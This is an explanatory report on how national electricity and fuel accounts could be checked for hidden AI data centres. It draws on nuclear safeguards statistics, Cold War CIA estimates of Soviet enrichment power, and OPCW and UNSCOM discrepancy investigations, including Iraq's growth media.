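Nuclear inspectors have used similar statistics for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) defines *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, as:

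- MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, its books should show 120 kg at the end. If a physical count finds 118 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. MUF is the nuclear equivalent of the residual in an electricity balance, and it is rarely zero at plants that handle powders and liquids. Inspectors calculate the standard error of the MUF from the errors of the individual measurements and test whether those errors could explain the MUF.

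The IAEA publishes the standard errors it expects at each kind of plant. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for stores of waste, with plutonium reprocessing at 1%. Energy statisticians rarely publish comparable figures.

The glossary also distinguishes two ways to conceal a theft. In "diversion into MUF", the thief leaves the records true and hopes that inspectors will mistake the missing material for measurement error. In the other, the thief falsifies the records so that they balance, and inspectors have to measure the material themselves to find the theft. A government that deletes a data centre from its electricity table and leaves a residual is using the first method, while omission and relabelling resemble the second.

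Accounting of this kind has found real losses. In 2005 a pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that several of the plant's safety indicators were not working and that the first warning came from the department that kept the nuclear accounts. The warning came about eight months after the leak began.

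### The detection limit

The *detection limit* is the smallest hidden load that a check would reveal with a stated probability at a stated rate of false alarms. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) derives the equivalent limit for nuclear material in two steps, which work equally well for electricity.

The verifier first chooses a threshold above which a gap raises an alarm. If there is no hidden load, the gap varies around zero, so a threshold of 1.645 standard errors gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

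A hidden load exactly as large as the threshold would be caught only half the time, because honest errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to enlarge it. To be caught 95% of the time, the load has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors:

- detection limit = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error ≈ 3.3 × standard error

In the imaginary country, the standard error is 1 TWh for the fuel estimate and 0.5 TWh for reported generation. The difference between them therefore has a standard error of 1.12 TWh, which gives a detection limit of 3.7 TWh a year. That is equivalent to a constant load of about 420 MW, so the secret 500 MW site is just large enough to be found reliably.

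Nuclear inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. Lyman recounts a 1990 calculation that applied the same formula to Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, assuming a 1% error and one stocktaking a year. The detection limit was 246 kg, more than 30 times the goal. The plant handles so much plutonium that even a small percentage error is a large amount, and the same is true of the electricity in national accounts.

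### Three illustrations

The table below applies the formula to three invented cases. The error is the standard error of the balance, as a share of all the electricity in it. Dividing the limit in TWh by 8.76 gives the equivalent constant power in gigawatts.

| Account | Electricity in a year | Assumed error | Standard error | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 10,000 TWh | 0.5% | 50 TWh | 165 TWh, or 19 GW |
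| Province | 300 TWh | 1% | 3 TWh | 9.9 TWh, or 1.1 GW |
| Local network | 5 TWh | 0.5% | 0.025 TWh | 0.082 TWh, or 9 MW |

The national limit is far too high to be useful. It equals about 18 sites the size of New Carlisle, the largest AI data centre now running, and is close to the 20 GW that all the AI chips counted by Koopmanschap and Barten would draw. Their count of chips with no known owner gives a ceiling of about 1 GW. The provincial check would probably catch a single site like New Carlisle, but it would miss most smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 10 to 100 MW. Of the three checks, only the local one could reliably find a site in that range.

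These limits assume that the state does not adjust its other records to match its false electricity figures. They also apply only to comparisons that the hidden load would affect. The verifier therefore needs to know the error of a fuel check if the state omitted the load from its figures, and the error of an output check if it relabelled the load as another use. For example, China's aluminium smelters use roughly 585 TWh a year. If a verifier knew to within 1% how much electricity the smelters should have needed, the detection limit for load relabelled as smelting would be about 2.2 GW.

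A published comparison can replace the assumed error for the national case. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (2018) compared China's apparent energy consumption with the government's revised total. The difference ranged from −3% to +2%. If that range covers about four standard errors, one standard error is 1.25%, and the limit for a 10,000 TWh country rises from 19 GW to about 47 GW. This figure is rough because the comparison covers all energy and both sides depend partly on Chinese statistics.

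The 1% figure for the province and the 0.5% figure for the local network are still assumptions. The local check would also require boundary meters that the state could not tamper with.

The correction to China's coal figures for 2012 shows how wrong an assumed error can be. A verifier who assumed an error of 0.5% would have been using figures that were about 15% too low. The coal added by the correction could have fuelled roughly 160 loads of 1 GW, more than eight times the 19 GW limit. Even after the correction, the IEA's table showed 68 million tonnes of coal without a recorded user, enough for another 18 such loads.

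### What lowers the limit

Local data help most, because the same percentage error is a smaller amount of electricity in a smaller account. Moving from the large country to the local network reduces the limit by a factor of 2,000, even though the assumed error stays at 0.5%.

Knowing roughly when a site started up also helps, because a constant bias cancels out when the verifier compares one year with another. Suppose the province's 1% error consists of a constant bias of 0.95% and a random error of 0.3% that changes every year. (The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.) The table shows three tests the verifier could run.

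| Test on the 300 TWh province | Standard error | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| One year's balance | 1.0% | 1.1 GW |
| Average of ten years' balances | 0.96% | 1.08 GW |
| Change from the year before start-up to the year after | 0.42% | 0.48 GW |

Comparing two years more than halves the largest load that could escape notice, because it cancels any bias that is the same in both years. Averaging ten years of data barely changes this limit, because averaging reduces only the random error. The comparison fails if the bias changes between the two years, for example because the statistics office adopted a new method in the year the site opened.

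Measurement bias can also build up. At a Japanese plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, powder stuck to the equipment year after year, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. According to Lyman, the instruments that measured the stuck powder were too inaccurate to rule out a theft. The operator had to spend $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment to reduce the figure to less than 10 kg.

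Hourly data provide many more measurements than annual data, and a data centre's load shows up in all of them. In one simulation, Pirlet and colleagues removed all the generation figures for six zones and tried to recover them from the remaining data. They recovered a zone's total generation in a given hour to within 360–610 MW. If these errors were independent from hour to hour, averaging over the 8,760 hours of a year would shrink them to between 4 and 7 MW. But Pirlet and colleagues note that real errors persist from one hour to the next, and that each operator has its own bias, which their method cannot remove. Hourly figures also need cleaning. *What are the real implications for CO2 as generation from renewables increases?* (2024) uses a reconciled version of the American hourly data, partly because the raw version contains missing and unrealistic values.

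A verifier with monthly data can look for a gap that appears and then persists. One method that Bonner and colleagues describe, Page's test, keeps a running score:

- new score = old score + (this month's gap ÷ its standard error) − k

If the result is negative, the score resets to zero. The constant k is half the gap that the verifier most wants to detect, measured in standard errors. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the score passes 4. A hidden load of one standard error adds about 0.5 to the score each month, so it typically takes eight or nine months to raise the alarm. A load of three standard errors takes about two months. Bonner and colleagues suggest running two such tests together, one tuned to sudden losses and one to slow ones.

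Later work cited by Bonner and colleagues showed that an annual balance of nuclear material is more likely than monthly balances to catch a thief who takes a little each month in the most favourable pattern. Some nuclear specialists in the 1980s had believed that monthly balances would detect more thefts. Monthly balances are better at catching a sudden theft, and they catch it sooner. For a data centre, monthly data would be most useful around the time it starts up, and annual totals once it has been running steadily.

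Additional records lower the limit much less if their errors are correlated. Averaging four independent checks of equal accuracy gives half the standard error of one check. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four reduces the standard error by only 8%. Several estimates of coal use that all start from the same mining statistics would have correlated errors like these, and if they shared all their errors, averaging them would not reduce the standard error at all. Statisticians seldom know these correlations, and Egginton reports that they usually set them to zero, which makes a group of related records look more reliable than it is.

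### Running many tests

A verifier who runs enough tests will find alarming gaps in perfectly honest accounts. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests is:

- 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Twelve monthly tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A 10,000 TWh country could be divided into about 33 provinces of 300 TWh each. Testing every province once a year would produce at least one false alarm in 82% of years, even if no province had any hidden load. Testing 2,000 local networks of 5 TWh each would produce about 100 false alarms a year.

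The usual remedy is to raise the threshold so that the whole set of tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Bonner and colleagues set their thresholds this way for a year's worth of nuclear balances. A simple version divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive:

| Tests in a year | False-alarm rate per test | Detection limit in standard errors | Limit for each area |
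|---|---|---|---|
| 1 province | 5% | 3.3 | 1.1 GW |
| 33 provinces | 0.15% | 4.6 | 1.6 GW |
| 1 local network | 5% | 3.3 | 9 MW |
| 2,000 local networks | 0.0025% | 5.7 | 16 MW |

Even with the stricter threshold, the local tests are about a hundred times more sensitive than the provincial ones. But the calculation depends heavily on honest errors following a normal distribution, which would almost never produce a gap of more than four standard errors. In practice, a clerk who enters a figure in the wrong unit can easily produce one.

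A verifier could instead accept more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the limit for a single test falls to about 2.5 standard errors, which would lower the large country's limit from 19 to 14 GW. Lyman argued for this kind of tradeoff in nuclear safeguards, comparing it to the stricter airport screening that people accepted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The tradeoff is more attractive if an alarm leads only to further questions rather than straight to an accusation.

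The verifier also has to count the tests that found nothing. An analyst who tries ten fuels, five years and three definitions of losses has run 150 tests, and the largest gap among them will look suspicious even if the state has hidden nothing. Choosing the tests and thresholds before seeing the figures avoids this problem. The verifier also has to check whether alarms share a cause, since a single error in a country's coal statistics could create gaps in its fuel, emissions and power-station accounts at once.

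## How American analysts used power accounts to study Soviet uranium enrichment

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts used electricity to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching for nuclear weapons. This is the closest precedent for using a country's power accounts to find a secret data centre, because the analysts were outsiders trying to measure a large, steady load that a government wanted to hide. The Soviet government treated information about electricity in the region as secret and censored what it published, so the analysts had no official electricity balance to test and had to build their own.

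### Why enrichment used so much electricity

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. A weapon usually needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. The plant works with uranium hexafluoride, a gas whose molecules are about 1% lighter if they contain uranium-235.

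In gaseous diffusion, compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. Each barrier changes the mixture so little that the plant needs a very long chain of stages, with the compressors running day and night. A centrifuge instead spins the gas at high speed, which forces the heavier molecules outwards and takes far less energy.

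Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium with how far the plant enriches it. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kWh per SWU and modern centrifuges about 50, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, though World Nuclear University (2025) gives up to 3,000 kWh for diffusion. The last row of the table uses about 211 SWU per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, the ratio implied by Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011).

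| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Constant power for 1 million SWU a year | 285 MW | 6 MW |
| Electricity per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium | 530,000 kWh | 11,000 kWh |

A diffusion plant large enough for a major weapons programme needed hundreds of megawatts. In the 1950s, supplying that much power required large power stations and several high-voltage lines, which were hard to hide.

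### Sizing the load from a censored photograph

The first large Soviet diffusion plant was at Novouralsk in the Urals, a closed city that American analysts called Verkh-Neyvinsk. The CIA tried two ways of estimating the plant's power supply. In one, CIA economists estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted what ordinary users needed, and attributed the remainder to nuclear sites. Ordinary use was large, and any error in estimating it carried over into the remainder. If ordinary users took 4,000 MW, a 10% error would shift the nuclear estimate by 400 MW.

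The other method was to trace the power lines. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves did this. Reeves started with a photograph, published in a Soviet magazine in July 1958, of the control room of the Urals power grid. It showed a wall-sized diagram of power stations, lines and substations, with the names and meters taped over by censors. Reeves had once controlled Boston's power supply from a similar room, but he had never seen a Soviet one and did not know what the symbols meant.

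Reeves identified the stations one at a time. He recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm by its unusual arrangement of lines, which matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. A British delegation had visited two other stations and counted five generators at one and eight at the other, and these counts matched the dots on two of the boards. Three large substations did not seem to serve any city, and he concluded that they supplied the region's three nuclear sites.

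Soviet publications supplied many of the missing details. A book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from a northern power station "to Sverdlovsk", the region's main city. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and found that the line would end at Novouralsk. The censors had also let through a second copy of the photograph, cropped slightly higher, and from it he inferred that the plant had another substation. Lowenhaupt reports that Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. Pictures taken from balloons helped him trace the lines through the forests.

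In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the Novouralsk plant received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and analysts concluded from the pictures that his estimate was about 10% too high. This was a good test of his work, although it compared his figure with another estimate rather than Soviet meter readings.

Most of Reeves's evidence came from the state he was investigating, so it was not independent. It was still useful because the censors mostly removed facts rather than replacing them with a consistent set of false ones. Reeves also had an easier task than a verifier searching a whole country, because the CIA already knew or suspected where the nuclear sites were. His work is therefore better evidence that outsiders can measure a hidden load than that they can find one.

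### Power capacity with no visible user

Two years later, analysts tried the opposite approach, starting with unexplained power and looking for its user. Officials had asked whether new industry south of Sverdlovsk might account for the area's large power capacity. The CIA's reply, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), combined satellite images with earlier aerial photographs and written sources.

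The analysts estimated that the Urals had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity, with another 3,500 to 4,000 MW planned or under construction. They judged that the Verkhniy Tagil power station, which had 800 MW of capacity and another 200 MW under construction, mainly served the diffusion plant. Many of the capacity figures came from written sources, including the Soviet press. The images mainly showed where the lines and substations were, and whether construction had begun.

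The analysts found no significant new industry in the cloud-free areas. This was weak evidence that none existed, because heavy cloud left only a few openings between Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk, where most of the search area lay. Near the town of Arti, two probable power lines disappeared under cloud, and the maps showed no industry there that would need them. Other sources suggested a chemical plant, but the analysts thought the power might have some undisclosed use. They also looked for two lines supposedly under construction from the town of Asbest, but could not see them in the clear areas.

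A surplus of capacity is also a poor measure of hidden load. Power stations keep some generators in reserve, and a government may build power stations before the factories they will supply. The 6,500 MW figure also excluded power sent to the Urals over a long-distance line from the Volga, so even a complete list of local power stations would not have given the region's total supply.

Some of the CIA's later capacity figures would have been unsuitable for this kind of search. The CIA's *Control Record for Supplemental Distribution* (1965) lists Soviet power stations of 24 MW and over. It bases its estimates of new capacity largely on published Soviet plans and on how much power local factories seemed to need. If an analyst had used those figures to check whether local factories explained the capacity, part of the match would have come from the way the estimates were made.

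### From power to output

The CIA wanted to know the power supply because it hoped to calculate how much enriched uranium the plants produced. At a plant whose efficiency does not change, output is proportional to electricity use:

- enrichment per year = electricity per year ÷ electricity per SWU

Bukharin finds in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants, based on overhead images and analysis of the grid. Their estimates of enriched uranium production were still very uncertain, because they knew the efficiency of American plants but not of Soviet ones, and overhead photographs could not show how well the machines inside worked.

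Podvig's reconstruction, based on information that Russian sources published decades later, shows roughly how large the error could be. Lowering Reeves's estimate by 10% leaves about 900 MW, or 7.9 TWh a year, enough for about 3.2 million SWU at 2,500 kWh per SWU. But Podvig estimates the capacity of the Novouralsk plants at only 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957, and 1.8 million in 1962 after a modernisation programme. An analyst who assumed the efficiency of a mature diffusion plant would have overestimated output by a factor of about two to three and a half, even with a good figure for the power.

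Taken at face value, the 1957 capacity implies that Novouralsk used almost 8,800 kWh per SWU. Some of the electricity probably went to the town and other work at the site, and Podvig's early capacity figures are estimates. Even so, early Soviet machines may well have been much less efficient than later ones.

The CIA's actual forecasts were also too high. An American estimate from the early 1960s, summarised in Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), put Soviet production of weapon-grade uranium at 76,000 kg by mid-1961, with a forecast total of 285,000 kg by mid-1966. The 1961 figure was fairly close. Producing that much would have taken about 16 million SWU, and linear interpolation between Podvig's capacity figures suggests that the Soviet plants had done about 13 million by then.

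The forecast was much further off. Producing another 209,000 kg in five years would have taken about 8.8 million SWU a year, but in 1963, near the middle of the period, all four Soviet plants together had a capacity of only about 5 million. Efficiency may not explain the whole error, since analysts can also expect new plants to open sooner than they do.

A separate check on uranium supply would not have narrowed the estimate much. The same American document put Soviet supplies at about 130,000 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1960. At the ratio of uranium to product in Podvig's reconstruction, this was enough for about 580,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium, more than seven times what the analysts thought the country had made. If an operator has plenty of an input to spare, knowing the supply gives only an upper limit on the plant's output.

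Power figures also revealed little about what a site was for. Reeves estimated that a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, north of Novouralsk, used up to 100 MW, but he could not tell what it did. It turned out to make and store nuclear weapons.

### The switch to centrifuges

While American analysts were measuring the diffusion plants, the Soviet Union was replacing diffusion with centrifuges, and American intelligence missed the change. A pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges began operating at Novouralsk in 1957. According to Bukharin, the first part of a much larger plant there started up in 1962, and the whole plant was running by 1964. Podvig dates the larger plant to 1964–66.

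In July 1964 American analysts judged in an official estimate that significant Soviet centrifuge production was unlikely, citing the size of the Soviet diffusion complex. They had measured a real electrical load and used it as evidence that the Soviet Union was not using centrifuges, which need very little power. In September 1969 American intelligence still regarded Soviet experiments with centrifuges as speculative, according to Nonproarchive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023).

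This was not because Americans thought centrifuges were impractical. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet programme, took the design to the West after his release. An American team of no more than 15 people then built and ran a set of centrifuges within 15 months, according to the National Security Archive. A report by their employer, Union Carbide, warned that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build (National Security Archive, 2012).

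Zippe patented the design in the West, and the Soviet Union's chief centrifuge designer later recalled that officials had decided not to protest. They wanted other countries to keep believing, wrongly, that Soviet plants still relied on diffusion. As a result, the Soviet Union could not patent its own invention abroad.

The power accounts could not have revealed the new plant. Podvig puts its capacity at about 0.72 million SWU a year, which raised Novouralsk's total by 40%. At 50 kWh per SWU, it would have needed a constant 4 MW. Early centrifuges may have used several times as much, but even 20 MW would have been far too little to detect, because the analysts could measure the site's supply only to within 15%, or about 150 MW.

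Over the following years, electricity use and enrichment output could move in opposite directions. The table uses Podvig's capacity figures for Novouralsk and the same typical rates for both years, 2,500 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 50 for centrifuges.

| Novouralsk | 1962 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion capacity, million SWU a year | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Centrifuge capacity, million SWU a year | Under 0.01 | 4.9 |
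| Total capacity, million SWU a year | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Electricity needed at full capacity | 4.5 TWh | 3.5 TWh |

An analyst who assumed the site still used only diffusion would have concluded that its capacity had fallen by about a fifth, when it had more than tripled. The actual electricity figures were probably higher, because Soviet machines were less efficient than these rates imply, but the analyst would still have underestimated capacity unless the early centrifuges were extremely wasteful.

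Soviet plants across the country phased out diffusion by the early 1990s. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reports that their electricity use fell about tenfold while their capacity grew two to three times. Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union produced 1,250 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium in all, give or take 120, and that centrifuges did about 70% of the country's enrichment work up to 1988.

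AI chips also do more computation per watt with each generation, although the gains are much smaller than the fiftyfold difference between diffusion and centrifuges. With cooling included, a 100 MW site could run about 62,000 H100s or, by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, newer chips with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s. Replacing the old chips could let the site do 60% more computation on the same electricity.

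## Deciding what a mismatch means

When two records disagree by more than honest errors can easily explain, at least one is probably wrong, but the verifier does not yet know which one or why. The cause could be a secret data centre, an unmeasured coal pile, smuggling or a misplaced decimal point. Wrongly accusing a state or missing a real violation could wreck an agreement.

### From a gap to an inspection

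The verifier should begin by saving dated copies of the original figures, because the state may revise them once it learns of the inquiry. Paper documents need copying even sooner. In July 1998 inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq, found a document listing the chemical bombs Iraq had used in the 1980s, about 6,000 fewer than Iraq had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it, even after the Security Council demanded it, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

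The next step is to look for causes other than a hidden load. Some involve lying by traders or local officials rather than the national government. Each cause should produce a particular pattern in the gap.

| Cause | How the gap would behave | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel going into or out of storage | It reverses later, and cannot exceed the storage space | Tank sizes, satellite images of coal yards |
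| Changing coal quality | It appears in tonnes but shrinks in energy units | Laboratory tests by the buyer and the seller |
| Shipments around New Year | An equal and opposite gap follows the next year | Sailing and arrival dates |
| Different definitions | It starts when a rule changes, often in many regions at once | The reporting rules behind both records |
| Tax evasion | It is largest for heavily taxed goods, and similar goods show the opposite gap | Tax rates and related trade codes |
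| False reports by local officials | It appears mostly where officials gain from a false figure | Surveys that bypass those officials |

A hidden data centre would create a gap that grows while the site starts up, then stays about the same in summer and winter and does not reverse. This pattern suggests a data centre but does not prove there is one, because a new reporting rule or an unlicensed smelter that a mayor has kept out of the statistics can also cause a lasting change from a particular date.

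If none of these causes fits, the verifier asks the state to explain. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, does this routinely when two governments report different amounts of trade. It sends them letters and a reply form that lists common causes. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) includes an option for governments that have rechecked their data and found nothing wrong.

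This openness resolves honest mistakes quickly, but it also helps a dishonest government fit its explanation to the evidence. Some Iraqi officials denied knowing about a subject until inspectors showed them proof, according to UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995). When the suspicion is serious, the verifier should therefore describe the gap but withhold some of the records that could test the government's explanation.

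A good explanation has consequences the verifier can check. Suppose the imaginary country with the secret 500 MW data centre says the unexplained 0.63 million tonnes of gas went to a fertiliser factory. That much gas would make about 0.9 million tonnes of ammonia, enough for roughly 1.5 million tonnes of urea, a common fertiliser. Farmers must have spread it or foreign buyers must have imported it. If neither happened, the explanation fails and the verifier has a second discrepancy.

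The last step is to ask for access to meters, sites and original records. A state can refuse, which may leave the case open for years. The OPCW spent more than 11 years questioning Syria about its chemical weapons declaration. In response, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and activities involving six chemical agents that it had not mentioned before. But at the end of 2024 the OPCW still considered 19 of the 26 issues it had raised unresolved (OPCW, 2025), and one of its investigation teams had been unable to visit the places it needed to see. OPCW (2026) repeats the judgement that the original declaration was neither accurate nor complete.

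Syria's government fell in December 2024. Between March 2025 and March 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 locations and collected over 6,000 documents, according to a speaker in Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

### How often honest records disagree

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an unusually clear count of how often two governments' records of the same trade disagree. Members report their yearly imports and exports of certain chemicals with both industrial and military uses, broken down by country, and the OPCW compares the importer's figures with the exporter's. According to Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy exists if the two figures differ by more than a set threshold, or if one country reports a transfer above the threshold and the other reports nothing. The threshold is 30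 tonnes for the chemicals with the widest industrial use.

For 2023, governments declared 807 transfers above the thresholds, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies. These involved 89 countries. The share for 2019 was almost the same, at 581 of 817 transfers (71%).

The OPCW guidance lists many ordinary causes for these mismatches and counts drafting errors among the most frequent, though nobody has shown that all of the mismatches are innocent. Officials confuse litres or tonnes with kilograms. Some read "1,500 tonnes" as fifteen hundred tonnes and others as one and a half. Exporters may name a country that the goods only passed through, and a government may not know about shipments to its own free-trade zones. Some countries record the full weight of a mixture when they should count only the listed chemical in it.

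A single difference in reporting can also produce several mismatches. In one of the guidance's examples, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture, while the importer declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other. The importer's amounts add up to 58 tonnes, but the comparison produces three discrepancies.

The rate depends heavily on how governments collect the data. For the most dangerous group of chemicals, both governments must notify the OPCW of each shipment in advance. They declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and the two sides' records matched for 28. An AI agreement could likewise require both countries to report each large transformer or gas cargo separately, instead of yearly totals.

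Inspections also show that flawed paperwork is common at ordinary sites. The OPCW carried out 200 inspections of chemical plants in 2024. It reports that inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", its term for unresolved doubts about compliance, but recommended adding information to the declarations in 108 cases.

A verifier could measure each planned check's false-alarm rate by running it on several countries that nobody suspects. If a fuel check raised an alarm in half of them, an alarm in the suspected country would be very weak evidence of hidden load.

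### How much an alarm should change the verifier's mind

The meaning of an alarm also depends on how often the check detects a real hidden load and on the prior, which is how likely a hidden load was before anyone ran the check.

Suppose the prior probability that a country has a hidden load is 2%, and the check detects 80% of hidden loads but raises a false alarm in 10% of honest countries. Among 1,000 such countries, it would raise an alarm in 16 of the 20 with a hidden load and 98 of the 980 without one. Since 16 of the 114 alarms would be real, a country with an alarm has about a 14% chance of having a hidden load. That is seven times the prior and easily enough to justify questions, but the country probably still has no hidden load.

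More alarms can change this quickly. An alarm is eight times as likely in a country with a hidden load as in an honest one (80% against 10%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by eight:

- odds after n alarms = (2 ÷ 98) × 8ⁿ

| Result | Chance of a hidden load |
|---|---|
| One check, no alarm | 0.5% |
| One alarm | 14% |
| Two independent alarms | 57% |
| Three independent alarms | 91% |
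| Three alarms from one shared source | 14% |
| Two independent alarms and one check with no alarm | 22% |

The alarms are independent if a false alarm in one check does not make a false alarm in another more likely. If one mistake in a country's coal statistics sets off three checks, the second and third alarms add no information, and the probability stays at about 14%.

Real checks usually share only some of their sources, but even a small overlap makes several alarms together weaker evidence. If one false alarm in twenty comes from a mistake that sets off all three checks, the probability of hidden load after three alarms is about 64% instead of 91%. If half of the false alarms come from such mistakes, the probability falls to about 17%. The verifier should find out which alarms share a source before adding them up.

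A check that finds no mismatch is evidence against a suspected hidden load only if that load would have affected the check. For example, aluminium output that matches the smelters' electricity use is evidence that the state has not relabelled other load as smelting. But it is not evidence about a data centre that the state left out of its accounts along with the power station supplying it, so the verifier should leave the smelter check out of the calculation for that suspicion.

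A high false-alarm rate can make a check almost worthless. If the rate were 70%, like the mismatch rate in the chemical trade, an alarm would raise the probability of a hidden load from 2% to less than 3%, even if the check never missed one.

The prior matters just as much, and choosing it takes judgement. A government that started with a 20% probability of a violation, perhaps because of a defector's report or a large number of missing chips, would reach 67% after one alarm. Two governments could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same mismatch shows a violation. They would be more likely to agree if they wrote down their priors and expected false-alarm rates before seeing the result.

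### Iraq's bacterial growth media

One of the clearest successes of this kind of reasoning involved growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Until July 1995 Iraq told UN inspectors that it had never had a biological weapons programme, only a military research project with ten staff. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), published that April, describes what the inspectors found when they compared how much growth medium Iraq had bought with how much it could have used.

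In 1988 an Iraqi government purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media. Iraq said the media were for testing samples in hospitals. But by its own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

Iraq explained the purchase as a one-off ordering mistake. Inspectors tested this against what a mistaken hospital order should have looked like.

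| If the order had been a mistake for hospitals | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Packages of 0.1 to 1 kg, since media spoil quickly once opened | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| The types that hospitals use most | A few other types, suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria |
| No more bulk orders | Signs of further bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990 |
| Less need for the health ministry to buy its own | The ministry kept buying small amounts, including kilograms of two media months after the agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of them |

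Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the media in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed them, along with the paperwork, after the 1991 Gulf War. If so, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. The government had also never sent those hospitals replacements, although it still had tonnes of the same media in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show that a health ministry warehouse had received the media, but later admitted they had been "recreated".

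Inspectors found other discrepancies that did not depend on the growth media. Iraq admitted buying four container-filling machines only after inspectors showed it evidence of the purchase. It then said bombing had destroyed them at a site called Salman Pak, although it had earlier said it moved all the equipment out before the air war and lost none there. Iraq denied trying to order anthrax strains suited to weapons, but a foreign supplier confirmed that it had. The design of Al Hakam, supposedly an animal-feed factory, included costly air filters that such a factory would not need. Iraq had also falsified a certificate stating where it would install a fermenter bought for the site.

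UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought materials to make biological weapons and had used some of them for that purpose. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but denied putting any agents into weapons. In August Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law and former head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled and deployed biological weapons, and handed over boxes of documents from Hussein Kamal's chicken farm.

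A verifier of electricity figures may not have evidence as strong as this. The purchase was almost 200 times a year's normal use, whereas a large hidden data centre might shift a national balance by less than 1%. Suppliers outside Iraq held some of the records, and inspectors could enter the sites and count what was there. They still needed four years to get an admission. UNSCOM later acknowledged that Iraq had seriously misled it throughout that time, and that it had to revise earlier favourable conclusions because it had reached them largely by accepting Iraq's declarations.

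### The balances that stayed open

After 1995 the inspectors had to check Iraq's claim that it had secretly destroyed many of its remaining banned weapons in the summer of 1991. Iraq had few records to prove this, so UNSCOM had to dig up the fragments and count them. By January 1999 it had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and for 43 to 45 of the 45 chemical and biological warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own.

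Other gaps were larger. Inspectors could not find the remains of about 50 conventional missile warheads or confirm what had happened to more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel. Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and that the contents would have decayed anyway. In 1997 and 1998 inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site and found the agent was still 94–97% pure.

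UNSCOM argued that if Iraq could not resolve the most important gaps, this would point to "more ominous explanations" for the other unverified parts of its account. Iraq replied that the inspectors should either prove that it still had weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM rejected this because Iraq controlled the information needed for such proof. Its suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had lied for years and had repeatedly denied the existence of documents that inspectors later found or Iraq later produced.

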